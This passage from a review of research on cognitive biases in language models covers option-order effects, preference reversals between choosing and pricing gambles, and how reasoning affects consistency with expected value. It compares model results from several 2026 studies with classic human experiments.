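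The order effect persisted under three other prompts, which told the models to act as a legal expert, to reason carefully, or to be ready to justify the rating. The instruction to reason carefully reduced the effect by 0.32 points in GPT-4o, about a fifth, and made no reliable difference in GPT-5.2. The instruction to be ready to justify the rating roughly doubled the effect in GPT-5.2, adding 0.39 points, but did not reliably change it in GPT-4o. The increase in GPT-5.2 resembles Simonson's finding that students showed a stronger attraction effect when they expected to justify their choices. It does not match Tetlock's finding that accountable people gave less undue weight to early information, though that bias is the opposite of the one the models showed.

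All of these prompts required the models to answer with only a number, so the models could not write out their reasoning. Bessis and colleagues left out chain-of-thought because it would have interfered with their test of intermediate judgments. This is also a reason to study chain-of-thought, because a model that states a provisional verdict halfway through its reasoning is doing much the same thing as one that gives an intermediate rating.

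### Averaging over orders

The usual remedy for option-order effects is to ask the question in several orders and average the answers. With two options, averaging the log-odds cancels a constant bias toward one position, but averaging choices made with minimum randomness can give each option a 50% share even when the model prefers one of them.

Yin and colleagues point out that asking once in a random order doesn't remove the order effect, because it only randomises which option benefits. They recommend asking repeatedly at a higher temperature, which can reveal the model's preference but takes many more calls.

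Four options have 24 possible orders and ten have more than three million, so researchers often use only the rotations of one list. For options A, B and C, the rotations are ABC, BCA and CAB. Each option appears once in every position, but B directly follows A in two of the three lists, and A never directly follows B. If neighbouring options influence each other, the result still depends on the original order.

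Huang and colleagues measured how often option order still changes answers after averaging over rotations, in decision models of the same kind as Jev. Across two open models and five sets of questions, shuffling the options changed 18.6% of answers from a single list and 9.3% of answers averaged over rotations. For Qwen3-8B on one set of bank customers' requests, the share of answers that changed after averaging rose from 0.3% with two options to 10.3% with 20. In the newer GPT-6 Luna, averaging halved the share across the five sets, from 13.2% to 6.6%.

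Their own method scores each option alone, keeps the few best, and compares those in every rotation of their ranking by score. It ignores the original order, so shuffling the options changed none of the two open models' answers. Accuracy was slightly lower than with ordinary rotation, at 65.8% against 66.8% for Qwen3-8B and 72.2% against 73.8% for Gemma 4 12B. An answer that never changes can still be biased. For example, sorting the options alphabetically would also give the same answer after every shuffle, but would always favour the option that landed in the model's preferred position. Rotation reduces that risk, but with three or more finalists it still uses only some of their possible orders.

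Averages can also hide effects that matter to someone who asks only once. A model that favours the first of two good options and the second of two poor ones may show no preference for either position on average. In *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*, the models' normal scores were very close to their averages over the four answer positions, because the test already spread its correct answers fairly evenly. The scores therefore did not reveal that some models avoided answer D.

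Averaging over one part of a procedure does not correct the other parts either. Averaged over both orders of evidence, GPT-4o's guilt ratings were about 4.2 without an intermediate assessment and 5.1 with one, a difference of nearly a full point. The same averages in people were 5.0 and 4.9, so averaging almost removed the intermediate assessment's influence on their ratings.

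## Preference reversals between choosing and pricing

Someone who prefers one gamble to another should also put a higher price on it. But people often choose a gamble that will probably pay a little over one that might pay a lot, then ask a higher price for the second. In a 2026 experiment, four language models showed the same pattern, though less often at their highest reasoning settings. Researchers still disagree about how much of this pattern is a real change of preference and how much is noise.

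### Bets and prices in people

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, built pairs of bets with about the same expected value. A typical pair was:

- a safer bet, with a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1 (expected value $3.95)
- a riskier bet, with a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2 (expected value $3.94)

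In the first experiment, 173 students chose one bet from each of 12 pairs. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. The results below come from six of those pairs. In the second experiment, 74 students named the highest price they would pay for each bet, and the results cover 66 of them. In the third, 14 students gave every answer three times and then played the bets for money.

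| Experiment | Chose safer bet, priced riskier one higher | Chose riskier bet, priced safer one higher |
|---|---|---|
| Selling prices, imaginary bets | 42.5% | 3.1% |
| Buying prices, imaginary bets | 27.1% | 12.7% |
| Selling prices, real bets | 32.1% | 4.8% |

The third experiment gave students a reason to state prices honestly. A roulette wheel produced an offer for each bet. If the offer was at least the student's price, the student sold the bet for the offered amount. Otherwise, the student played the bet. The stated price therefore affected only whether the sale happened, and asking too much could only make a student turn down offers worth more than the bet.

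The students didn't seem indifferent when they chose, either. In the first experiment they rated the strength of each preference from 1 to 4. For choices of the safer bet, the average rating was 3.10 when their prices contradicted the choice and 3.06 when their prices agreed with it.

In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding as applied to economics. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017) recount in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* that Grether and Plott expected stronger incentives and stricter controls to remove or greatly reduce the reversals, but the reversals persisted. Grether and Plott even reported that incentives made them stronger, though economists have since questioned the measure behind that conclusion. Lichtenstein and Slovic found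 in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* that gamblers in a Las Vegas casino also reversed their preferences, both on favourable bets and on bets that lose money on average.

Collins and James (2015) note that Cox and Grether made preference reversals less common in a 1996 study. Some experiments have found that, after repetition and feedback, reversals occur equally often in both directions.

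### Why a price question favours the large prize

Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that because a price is an amount of money, people start from the amount they could win. They then adjust downwards for the chance of not winning, but not far enough. The safer bet needs only a small adjustment, so its price is about right, while the riskier bet needs a large one and is overpriced. When people choose, they have no such starting point and can compare the two chances of winning directly. This is the compatibility account, in which an attribute counts for more when it is in the same units as the answer.

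The prices in the first experiment fit this account. On average, students asked for $3.56 more than the expected value of the riskier bets and 7 cents less than that of the safer ones.

The second experiment had 49 pairs of bets, enough to see which features affected choices and which affected prices. The larger the riskier bet's prize was relative to the safer bet's, the more students priced the riskier bet higher (a correlation of 0.55), but this ratio had almost no correlation with how many chose the safer bet (−0.03). The difference between the bets' possible losses had a correlation of 0.82 with choices and no differential effect on prices. People therefore seem to give weight to different facts about the same bets when pricing them than when choosing between them.

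The interviews after the third experiment show how reasons can produce a preference reversal. In a transcript that Lichtenstein and Slovic published, one student priced a bet with an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600 points at 550, because he had about a one-third chance of winning and 550 is about a third of 1,600. This leaves out the likely loss of 150 points, which lowers the expected value to 385. He priced a bet with a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points at 400, because he couldn't reasonably ask for more. But he said he would play the second bet every time, because it was a sure thing.

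Lichtenstein then showed him how these answers could lose him money. He would pay 550 points for the first bet, swap it for the second, which he preferred, and sell the second for 401. He would be left with neither bet and 149 fewer points, and the cycle could start again. He saw the problem but could not bring himself to price the first bet below 400, because he thought it was worth more, or to say that he would rather play it than the second. He had a good reason for each answer, and recognising the contradiction gave him no reason to give up one rather than the other. Of the 11 students interviewed, six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after hearing about the money-losing cycle, and two refused to change anything.

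Reversals could also arise without any bias in pricing, if people's preferences are circular. Someone might prefer the riskier bet to $4, $4 to the safer bet, and the safer bet to the riskier one. They would then choose the safer bet even though accurate prices would put the riskier one higher. Loomes and Pogrebna tested this by having people choose repeatedly between each bet and various sure amounts, then inferring each bet's value from those choices. The usual reversals largely disappeared with these inferred values, but were strong when the same people stated prices directly. Circular preferences therefore explain little of the effect, and something about naming a price explains most of it.

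Compatibility may not fully explain the reversals, because Loomes and Pogrebna found that people overvalued all the bets. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) offers another account, based on how hard options are to compare. It reports that people tend to choose the earlier of two payments but put a higher present value on the later one. Compatibility could explain that result too if the later payment is larger, since a question about present value also asks for an amount of money.

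### The same test on four language models

A preregistered experiment posted online in May 2026 ran this test on Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. It used 28 pairs of bets, each with one safer and one riskier bet. In some pairs the two bets had nearly equal expected values, and in others one was modestly better. Eight more pairs, in which one bet was better in every respect, served as checks.

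For each pair, the models answered three questions: which bet they preferred, what selling price they put on the safer bet, and what selling price they put on the riskier one. Each answer came from a separate call with no memory of the others. Each model answered every question 10 times in each of three formats, at both its lowest and highest reasoning settings. The formats gave the probabilities as decimals, gave them as fractions, or described the bets as things the model owned. With 36 pairs, this came to 25,920 calls.

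Let p be the share of choices that go to the safer bet, and q the probability that the model prices the safer bet higher, counting ties as half. If a choice and a pair of prices are drawn independently, the probability that they disagree is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q.

The first term is the usual human reversal, choosing the safer bet and pricing the riskier one higher. The second is the opposite reversal.

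Suppose a model chooses the safer bet in 8 of 10 answers, so p = 0.8. It prices the safer bet higher 30% of the time, the riskier bet higher 60%, and the two equally 10%. Splitting the ties evenly gives q = 0.35. The inconsistency rate is 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.59.

Some of that disagreement may come from pairing answers at random. The pairing with the least disagreement matches as many choices of the safer bet as possible with prices that also favour it. In 100 pairs of answers, at most 35 can agree on the safer bet and 20 on the riskier one, so at least 45 must disagree. The lower bound on the disagreement rate is |p − q|, here 0.45.

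These are the averages over the four models, with probabilities given as decimals:

| | Lowest reasoning settings | Highest reasoning settings |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency rate | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Chose safer bet, priced riskier one higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose riskier bet, priced safer one higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Lower bound | 34.2% | 27.1% |

The 48.4% inconsistency rate means little by itself, because a model that answered at random would have a rate of 50%. But the models reversed mostly in the human direction at both settings, whereas random answers would split evenly between the two directions and have a lower bound of zero.

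More reasoning reduced the inconsistency rate in all four models, most in Claude and least in GPT-5.5. The average rate fell by 17.7 percentage points, but its lower bound fell by only 7.1. The other 10.6 points came from less disagreement above the bound, which is disagreement that a better pairing of the same answers could have removed. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from the models giving more repeatable answers, and less from their choices and prices moving closer together.

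The inconsistency rate was low for pairs in which one bet had both the better probability and the better payoff. This shows that the models could compare bets and give sensible prices. It doesn't help much in choosing between explanations, because attention to the payoff would cause no reversals in these pairs and ordinary noise would cause few.

The author cautions that the improvement might come from writing more, since visible answers at the highest settings were about 10 times as long, averaging 452 tokens against 47. Gemini is a partial counterexample, because its inconsistency fell while its visible answers stayed about the same length (52 tokens against 48). The author also notes that the models may have recognised a famous experiment and reproduced its result, which a test with less typical gambles could check.

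Compatibility could explain the models' reversals, with a price question making the large prize more prominent. Alternatively, a model might calculate the expected value when asked for a price but prefer the more certain bet when asked to choose. These answers would be inconsistent, because a risk-averse chooser should also lower the price of the riskier bet. If compatibility is the cause, models should price the riskier bet above its expected value, as the students did, whereas a model that calculates expected value would price it at that value.

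Inferring prices from choices, as Loomes and Pogrebna did, removes one source of inconsistency because subjects never have to state a price. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) takes a similar approach, fitting a logit model to language models' choices to calculate how much money each feature, such as a view, is worth to them. That amount is the weight on the feature divided by the weight on price, so it does not depend on how decisive the language model is. But the amounts differed greatly between models and changed when the researchers paraphrased the prompts. Many smaller models had strong order effects or made choices that the logit model explained poorly.

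### How much noise can explain

Lichtenstein and Slovic considered whether careless answers could explain their results. Suppose a share t of true preferences favours the safer bet, and people report the opposite of their true preference with one fixed probability when choosing and another when pricing. Write a and d for the shares of consistent answers (safer both times, riskier both times), and b and c for the two kinds of reversal. Then

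t(1 − t) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c)).

The left side cannot exceed 0.25 for any share t, but it was roughly 0.27 to 0.3 in the three experiments. Since these values are close to the limit, Lichtenstein and Slovic also tested the nearest possible case, t = 0.5, which requires the two kinds of reversal to be equally common. They clearly rejected it in all three experiments.

This test assumes that everyone makes errors at the same rates. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) relax that assumption in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*. In their model, each person has one fixed value for a gamble, and choosing and pricing each add a random error to it. The errors can be larger in one task than in the other, but must be symmetric around zero.

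For a single person, the preferred option should then come out ahead at least half the time in both tasks. The two shares can differ, but they must fall on the same side of one half. A person with p = 0.8 and q = 0.55 could have one stable preference and be noisier when pricing, but if q were 0.35, the person could not have the same preference in both tasks. The first case has a lower bound of 0.25 on the May 2026 measure, so a positive bound shows only that p and q differ, which unequal noise can cause without any change in preference.

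Even the second case can arise in a group of people with stable preferences. Suppose 60% of people prefer the safer bet. They always choose it, but their prices are noisy and they price it higher only 58% of the time. The other 40% prefer the riskier bet and always price it higher, but choose at random. Overall, 80% of choices favour the safer bet, but only about 35% of prices do.

O'Donoghue and colleagues reanalysed 323 earlier experiments on people. In 72% of them, people favoured the safer option more when choosing between options than when pricing them. But under the strongest assumptions about noise and the spread of preferences, only 20% of the experiments differed significantly from what stable preferences allow, and under the weakest assumptions, 3% did. These figures are low partly because the tests are weak. Most experiments report only two percentages, which many combinations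 of preferences and noise can produce.

A further analysis used newer data in which the same people made choices and gave valuations. If preferences and errors are normally distributed, these data were inconsistent with stable average preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of problems. Surprisingly, the direction varied, with choices more risk averse than valuations in about half the groups and less risk averse in the rest.

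That result may not contradict Lichtenstein and Slovic. The newer experiments obtained valuations from price lists, in which people make a series of choices between a gamble and different amounts of money. Loomes and Pogrebna also found few of the usual reversals when they inferred values from choices, but many when people named prices. The usual direction of reversal may therefore depend on people having to state a number.

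Noise can also favour one direction if it is lopsided, which the symmetric model rules out. Loomes and Pogrebna describe MacCrimmon and Smith's argument that this can happen when the bets have different ranges of sensible prices. In the example above, a sensible price for the safer bet can't exceed $4, but one for the riskier bet could be as high as $16. Someone unsure of both values therefore has far more room to overprice the riskier bet. If this explains the reversals, asking for an equivalent probability instead of a price should produce the opposite pattern. A 2007 experiment by Butler and Loomes found some support for this. It would be easy to ask a language model for equivalent probabilities too.

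Researchers could in principle test for noise much better with language models than with people, since they can repeat one question to one model as often as they like. The averages from May 2026 are not enough for this. Subtracting the rate of the second kind of reversal from the rate of the first gives p − q, which averaged 29 percentage points at the lowest settings and 20 at the highest, but gaps of that size could occur with p and q both above or both below one half. The test depends on how many individual pairs have p clearly above one half and q clearly below it, and 10 choices per pair are too few to be sure. An indifferent model would choose the safer bet at least eight times out of 10 about 5% of the time.

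One explanation proposed for the experiment's results is that even a single model may behave like a group, switching between several ways of answering that are each consistent in themselves. If the price question makes one of them more likely than the choice question does, the model's overall answers to the two questions will conflict.

### Stated values and neutral answers

Forcing a model to pick one option also makes a weak preference look the same as a strong one. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) studied this with 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity. They asked 24 models which of two values mattered more, then had them choose actions in 3,000 dilemmas where the values conflicted. They ranked the values once using the stated preferences and once using the choices, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1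 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

When the models had to pick a side in both the questions about values and the dilemmas, the correlation between the two varied widely between models. Mahajan and colleagues then let the models answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the questions about values, and left those answers out of the ranking. The correlation with the forced choices in the dilemmas rose considerably, from about 0.2 to 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. But when models could also give neutral answers to the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them.

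The increase probably occurred because the neutral answers removed comparisons in which the model had no clear preference. Neutral answers made up between 48% and 100% of the answers about values, depending on the model. Some models also gave neutral answers to nearly all the dilemmas, which left few choices from which to rank 16 values. The later fall to a correlation near zero may therefore mean only that the second ranking is mostly noise, not that the models' words and actions conflict.

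A gap of this kind is also weaker evidence of inconsistency than a reversal between choosing and pricing, because a dilemma adds new facts, while the bets stay the same when the question changes from a choice to a price. Someone who generally puts truthfulness above privacy can sensibly protect privacy when the lie is small and the harm from disclosure is large.

Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own stated ranking of priorities into its instructions before giving it the dilemmas. This did not reliably make the model's choices match its ranking, and it made agreement worse in the Claude models.

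### Choosing and rejecting

There seems to be no published test of whether language models decide differently when rejecting an option instead of choosing one. The custody experiment would be easy to adapt, with new scenarios that a model would not recognise and the options presented in both orders. Reason-based choice predicts that, as with Parent B, the share choosing the option with more good and more bad features and the share rejecting it will add up to more than 100%.

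Such a test would have to allow for the possibility that the model is less decisive when it rejects than when it chooses. Lower decisiveness moves an option's rejection share towards 50%, which pushes the total above 100% if the model usually chooses that option and below 100% if it usually doesn't. The test should therefore include options of both kinds. A total above 100% for both kinds would support the reason-based account, because lower decisiveness could not produce this pattern.

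## How reasoning changes choices between gambles with stated odds

When a question gives every payoff and its probability, a model can calculate each gamble's average payoff, or expected value, and pick the gamble with the higher one. The evidence that reasoning makes models more consistent is strongest for these choices. Two experiments from 2026 found that reasoning models come close to maximising expected value, while models that answer directly often don't. Reasoning helped less when arithmetic couldn't settle the choice.

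### What a model calculates

One of the experiments included this choice:

- A: a 33% chance of 100, otherwise nothing
- B: a 34% chance of 96, otherwise nothing

A model that reasons first could settle it in three steps:

1. A pays 0.33 × 100 = 33 on average.
2. B pays 0.34 × 96 = 32.64 on average.
3. A pays 0.36 more, so choose A.

Each of the first two steps uses information about only one gamble, so its result stays the same if the gambles swap places or a third is added. Someone who always takes the gamble with the highest number also can't have circular preferences. Choosing by reasons doesn't guarantee this consistency, because someone could say that A pays more or that B is likelier to win, and whichever reason comes to mind first may decide the choice.

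The third step goes beyond arithmetic by assuming that only the average payoff matters. Someone who values a sum at its square root would compare 0.33 × 10 = 3.30 with 0.34 × 9.80 = 3.33 and choose B, and would be just as consistent. Reasoning could therefore make a model more consistent, more risk neutral, or both, and a test that rewards risk neutrality can't distinguish between these possibilities.

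### Four tests of consistency

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet four conditions is maximising the expected value of some utility function. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, turned each condition into a test for language models:

| Condition | What it requires | Example of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The chooser prefers one of any two options or is indifferent | $100 today or $105 tomorrow, in both orders; the answer should not change |
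| Transitivity | Preferring A to B and B to C means preferring A to C | All three pairings of a lie that saves a life, a truth that costs one and a silence that costs one |
| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | $20 for certain or a gamble between $30 and $10, with the chance of $30 rising from 0% to 100%; the choice should switch once |
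| Independence | Mixing both options with the same third one leaves the preference unchanged | $30 or $20, then a 67% chance of either with $10 otherwise |

The score is the share of cases in which a model meets the condition. Models with thinking enabled scored consistently higher than models without it, across families and sizes. Tak and colleagues conclude that models without thinking fail too often to be a sound basis for economic decisions.

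The tests are narrower than the conditions they are named after. The completeness test mostly measures order effects. Because the models always gave their most probable answer, even a slight bias towards one position could reverse a close choice. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that continuity rules nothing out when the list of options is finite. For example, someone who prefers the certain $20 to a 95% chance of $30, but takes the $30 when its chance is 100%, could be indifferent at 97%. The continuity test instead detects models that switch back and forth, accepting a gamble and then refusing a better one.

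For continuity and independence, the prompts also told the models to maximise their monetary gain, so a model could pass by calculating well even if it had no stable preference of its own. The independence example in the table is also easy because one option pays more at the same odds, so anyone who likes money should choose it both times. People are known to violate independence in harder cases, where they choose between a certain prize and a larger but riskier one.

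Models can also be consistent without reasoning. Buchanan and Foster had twelve models choose between investments by answering with a single token, and the models' rankings were almost always transitive. Andrews describes a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5 divided budgets between two goods. It averaged above 0.997 on an index where 1 means full consistency, better than people in similar experiments, though the study used relatively few budgets. Buchanan and Foster's models were less consistent when the presentation changed. They showed position bias, and adding a strictly worse third investment changed how strongly they preferred one of the original two.

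### A sharp switch at equal expected value

Tak and colleagues also tested how models respond as a gamble gets better. The models chose between a guaranteed $10, $20, $50 or $100 and a gamble with a 30% to 70% chance of paying out. The gamble's average payoff was 5% to 15% above or below the guaranteed amount. If the guaranteed amount is $20, for example, a risk-neutral chooser takes a 40% chance of $55, which averages $22, but refuses a 40% chance of $45, which averages $18.

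With thinking enabled, the small open model Qwen3-4B followed expected value almost exactly, switching sharply from the certain amount to the gamble at the point where their expected values were equal. Further estimates suggested that it used the stated probabilities without much distortion and valued money almost in proportion to the amount. The prompts did not tell it to maximise money, so risk neutrality seems to have been its default. Improving the gamble often had little effect on how frequently models without thinking chose it.

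That weak response could still be consistent, because the chooser with square-root utility would refuse every gamble in this experiment. Even with a 70% chance of winning, the gamble would have to average 43% more than the certain amount, and the best ones averaged only 15% more. By contrast, all twelve models that Buchanan and Foster tested without reasoning were risk averse. Those models chose between investments described by expected return and standard deviation, though, so the two results are hard to compare directly.

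A test with coin flips gives clearer evidence that direct answers can go wrong. The models could accept or reject a bet with an even chance of winning one amount or losing another, each between $5 and $14. Qwen3 with thinking put about equal weight on gains and losses. According to the fitted equation, several models without thinking were more likely to accept when the possible loss was larger, which no sensible attitude to risk can explain.

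The tendency to follow expected value may also predate reasoning models. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (2024) found that GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and other models of the time followed expected value more closely than people do, even when simulating or predicting people's choices.

### Where thinking did not produce consistency

Some odd patterns of choice remained with thinking. In one task, the models could bet, for the same prize, on drawing a red ball from an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls or from an urn of 50 balls in an unknown mix. Most models almost always chose the known urn, with or without thinking, a much stronger tendency than people usually show. Olmo 3 7B Instruct mostly followed the order of the options, which made it look like an exception.

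The experiment can't establish that this ambiguity aversion is a departure from rational choice, as Tak and colleagues treat it, because only bets on red paid. Someone who suspects that the unknown urn holds fewer red balls should choose the known one, and someone who thinks the chances are equal can choose either. Choosers would violate expected utility only if they preferred the known urn both when betting on red and when betting on black, since the unknown urn can't be short of both colours.

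The models were more clearly inconsistent in a test of buying and selling prices. People usually ask more to give up a mug than they would pay to get one. Psychologists call this the endowment effect, and it mostly prevents trades. All the models tested asked for less than they would pay. For mugs, notebooks and other small items, Qwen3-4B with thinking would on average pay at most $7.89 and sell for no less than $5.17. At those average prices, it would lose $2.72 each time it bought an item and sold it back, and a trading partner could repeat this to keep taking its money.

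The models may read "sell" as "get rid of", which could explain part of the gap but not all of it. The average selling price was $3.84 in prompts where the owner wanted to get rid of the item, and only slightly higher, at $4.13, in prompts where the item was a gift that someone else wanted to buy. Tak and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful makes them name a fair price rather than the lowest they would accept. The result fits the preregistered experiment on choosing and pricing, where an average inconsistency rate of 31% remained at the highest reasoning settings.

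Qwen3-4B with thinking also appeared to require less compensation for a longer delay, when someone who dislikes waiting should require more. The larger Qwen3-8B showed the expected pattern with or without thinking, but one published trace shows it struggling to choose between $100 today and $105 tomorrow. It calculated that at a realistic interest rate the $100 would grow to only $100.05 by the next day, which makes the $105 better. But because the question gave no interest rate, it went back and forth and finally answered that it was indifferent.

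Another trace shows that a model can reason at length without calculating anything. When asked whether it preferred $20 or $30, Qwen3-8B generated reasoning about whether an AI can have preferences about money. The reasoning ended with a plan to answer "Indifferent", but the model's final answer was $30.

### Emotional prompts

Thinking also seems to make models respond more strongly to emotional prompts. Tak and colleagues told models to play a person who felt afraid, angry, sad or happy. With thinking enabled, fear made Qwen3-4B refuse almost every gamble, even when the prompt described the fear as mild. Anger made it gamble more, including when the gamble paid less on average than the certain amount.

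Pretending to feel an emotion could lead a model to choose against its own correct calculation. In one moral dilemma, the first option saved one life for certain. The second had a 25% chance of saving five lives and a 75% chance of saving three, so even its worse outcome saved more people. When Qwen3-4B was pretending to be afraid, it calculated that the second option would save 3.5 lives on average, but chose the first, giving the reason that a frightened person would want certainty. When it was pretending to be angry, it chose the second.

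This is probably better described as following instructions than as an emotional bias. The model was prompted to play a frightened person, and reasoning let it work out how such a person would choose. Similarly, gpt-oss-120B showed a large framing effect when the prompt named the experiment. This is still a practical risk because an instruction about mood or personality could change a model's decisions even when the facts stay the same.

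Tak and colleagues also induced emotions without instructions, by adding a pattern associated with an emotion directly to the network's internal activity. The fear pattern made Qwen3-4B progressively more risk averse, though at moderate strengths the model still preferred better gambles to worse ones. Applying the pattern only while the model was reasoning had broadly the same effect as applying it throughout, which suggests that much of its influence on the choice came through the reasoning. When models judged wrongdoers with thinking on, added anger tended to increase blame and recommended punishment, but with thinking off, the increase shrank, vanished or reversed in some models.

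### Twenty models and three pairs of gambles

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Luise Ge, Yongyan Zhang and Yevgeniy Vorobeychik compared 20 models with 360 people and with an imaginary chooser who always maximises expected value. Six of the 20 were intermediate training versions of the open Olmo 3 models. Everyone chose between the same three pairs of gambles. In the loss version of each pair, the payoffs became amounts to lose:

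| Option A | Option B | Average of A | Average of B | Maximiser's choice, gains | Maximiser's choice, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33 | 32.64 | A | B |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 | 3,500 | A | B |
| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 | 0.80 | B | A |

Ge and colleagues presented each pair of gambles in both orders, with three different instructions about explaining the choice, and with either stated odds or a list of past outcomes. This came to 324 questions, each asked 10 times. They then correlated how often a model chose a given option on each question with the maximiser's choices. The correlations were 0.86 to 1 for the frontier reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and below 0.5 for the frontier conversational models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5).

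People had a correlation of only 0.14. The gambles resemble classic problems on which people depart from expected value, and Ge and colleagues suggest that their selection of gambles explains the low figure, so it is not a general measure of how well people choose. The conversational models did not simply behave like people. The closest match, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a correlation of 0.42 with the human choices.

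A low correlation with the maximiser doesn't prove inconsistency either. The chooser with square-root utility is consistent, yet would take B in all three gain versions and so disagree with the maximiser on two of them. Swapping the order of the options is a better test of consistency. It barely changed the reasoning models' choices but strongly affected those of the conversational models. People were also fairly consistent by this measure, though a group that splits close to 50–50 on every question would score well whatever caused the split. Near-even splits can't explain the reasoning models' scores, because these models were generally more decisive than the conversational ones.

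The results on gains and losses are harder to interpret. In the disease problem, the two wordings describe the same outcomes. Here, winning 3,500 and losing 3,500 are different outcomes, so a sensible person may treat them differently. Ge and colleagues call a chooser consistent if the share choosing A in the gain version equals the share choosing B in the loss version. Take the second pair:

- A risk-neutral chooser takes the gamble on gains and the certain loss, and counts as consistent.
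- Someone who takes the certain gain but gambles on the loss, as prospect theory predicts, also counts as consistent.
- Someone who always avoids risk takes the certain 3,500 both times, and counts as inconsistent.

The reasoning models' high scores therefore fit the finding that they follow expected value, but don't show that their choices would stay the same if the wording changed. When Payne changed the story used to present gambles of equal expected value, turning on thinking made little difference to Claude's framing effects.

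The biggest limitation is that Ge and colleagues used only three pairs of gambles. They found that the split between reasoning and conversational models was far too large to come from random variation in the answers, but that doesn't show whether other gambles would give the same result. Three pairs are also too few to tell much about the shape of a model's utility. One curve fitted to GPT-5.1's choices had an exponent of 0.87, which means slightly diminishing returns to money. Yet the reported 95% interval for that exponent runs from 1.28 to 1.35, which means increasing returns. Very different curves evidently fit the same few choices almost equally well.

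### Past outcomes instead of odds

In most of the questions, Ge and colleagues replaced the stated odds with histories of 20 or 100 past payoffs, so a model had to estimate each gamble's average payoff from a list. This made every frontier model's choices less like the maximiser's and more like people's. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 changed little, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed more, and the conversational models changed a great deal. People's choices, by contrast, became more like the maximiser's.

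The open reasoning models also lost much of their advantage. With stated odds they had behaved almost exactly like the maximiser, but most of them, especially the smaller ones, moved far from it when they saw histories. Their consistency seems to have depended partly on being given odds they could multiply directly.

Extra arithmetic may explain part of the change, because a history requires the models to count or add a long list of payoffs, whereas stated odds need one multiplication per option. But many models came closer to the maximiser with 100 past payoffs than with 20, even though the longer list takes more counting. This also makes it unlikely that the histories were too long for the models to read.

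### Training in mathematics or writing out the calculation

The commercial reasoning models may differ from the conversational ones in many ways, so Ge and colleagues also compared open models from the same families. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaved like the conversational models, while the version trained for mathematics behaved like the reasoning models. The Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3-30B differed in the same way, as did the Instruct and Think versions of Olmo 3 7B. The smaller reasoning models followed expected value closely when the odds were stated, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. Ge and colleagues conclude that training in mathematical reasoning is probably the main reason.

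The Olmo models complicate that conclusion. Their later training has three stages: imitating example answers, learning from comparisons between answers, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. With stated odds, the Think version already behaved almost exactly like the maximiser after the first stage, and the later stages made little difference. The Instruct version started from the Think version as it stood after that first stage, so it had already received the reasoning training, yet it ended up behaving like a conversational model.

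Training in reasoning is therefore not enough by itself. Later training may have erased what the Instruct version had learned, or the model may still be able to calculate expected values but no longer do so before it answers. The second explanation fits the results for Qwen3-4B, which Tak and colleagues made more or less consistent by turning thinking on or off. Asking the Olmo Instruct model to write out the expected values before choosing would help distinguish the two explanations.

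### Asking for an explanation

Ge and colleagues also tested whether asking for an explanation changes the choice. They asked for only "A" or "B" in one instruction, the letter plus one brief sentence of explanation in another, and the letter plus a brief mathematical explanation in the third.

Most of the conversational models, both commercial and open, agreed most with the maximiser when they gave a one-sentence explanation. Asking for a mathematical explanation instead often lowered agreement, though it should have helped most if working through the numbers is what makes models consistent. In Claude Haiku 4.5, both kinds of explanation reduced agreement.

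The reasoning models varied more. The requests made little difference to the choices of GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, Olmo 3 7B Think or the mathematical version of Qwen2.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the same pattern as the conversational models. Qwen3-30B-Thinking and Olmo 3 32B Think made similar choices with no explanation and with a one-sentence explanation, but their choices changed significantly when they were asked for mathematics.

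Ge and colleagues suggest that because conversational models were not trained for mathematical reasoning, asking them for mathematics makes them write more but not choose more rationally. However, the experiment did not separate explaining before the choice from explaining after it, and the instructions mention the answer letter first. If a model gives its letter first, its explanation can't influence the choice.

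Any effect would then have to come from the request itself. Simonson's students also chose differently when they merely expected to justify their choices. But reasoning models can calculate before they write either the letter or the explanation, which may be why the request had no effect on several of them. If some models did explain first, a long calculation might have reached the limit of 1,024 tokens per answer before the model gave its choice, and the analysis left out answers with no valid choice.

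## How reasoning changes judgments that have no calculable answer

Most decisions don't come with odds and payoffs from which a model could calculate an answer. Examples include whether a manager should drop a failing project and whether a better knife is worth the extra money. In most tests of such judgments, reasoning before answering did not make language models less sensitive to context, and in some it made them more sensitive. However, the evidence has several weaknesses, and in a few tests reasoning reduced this sensitivity.

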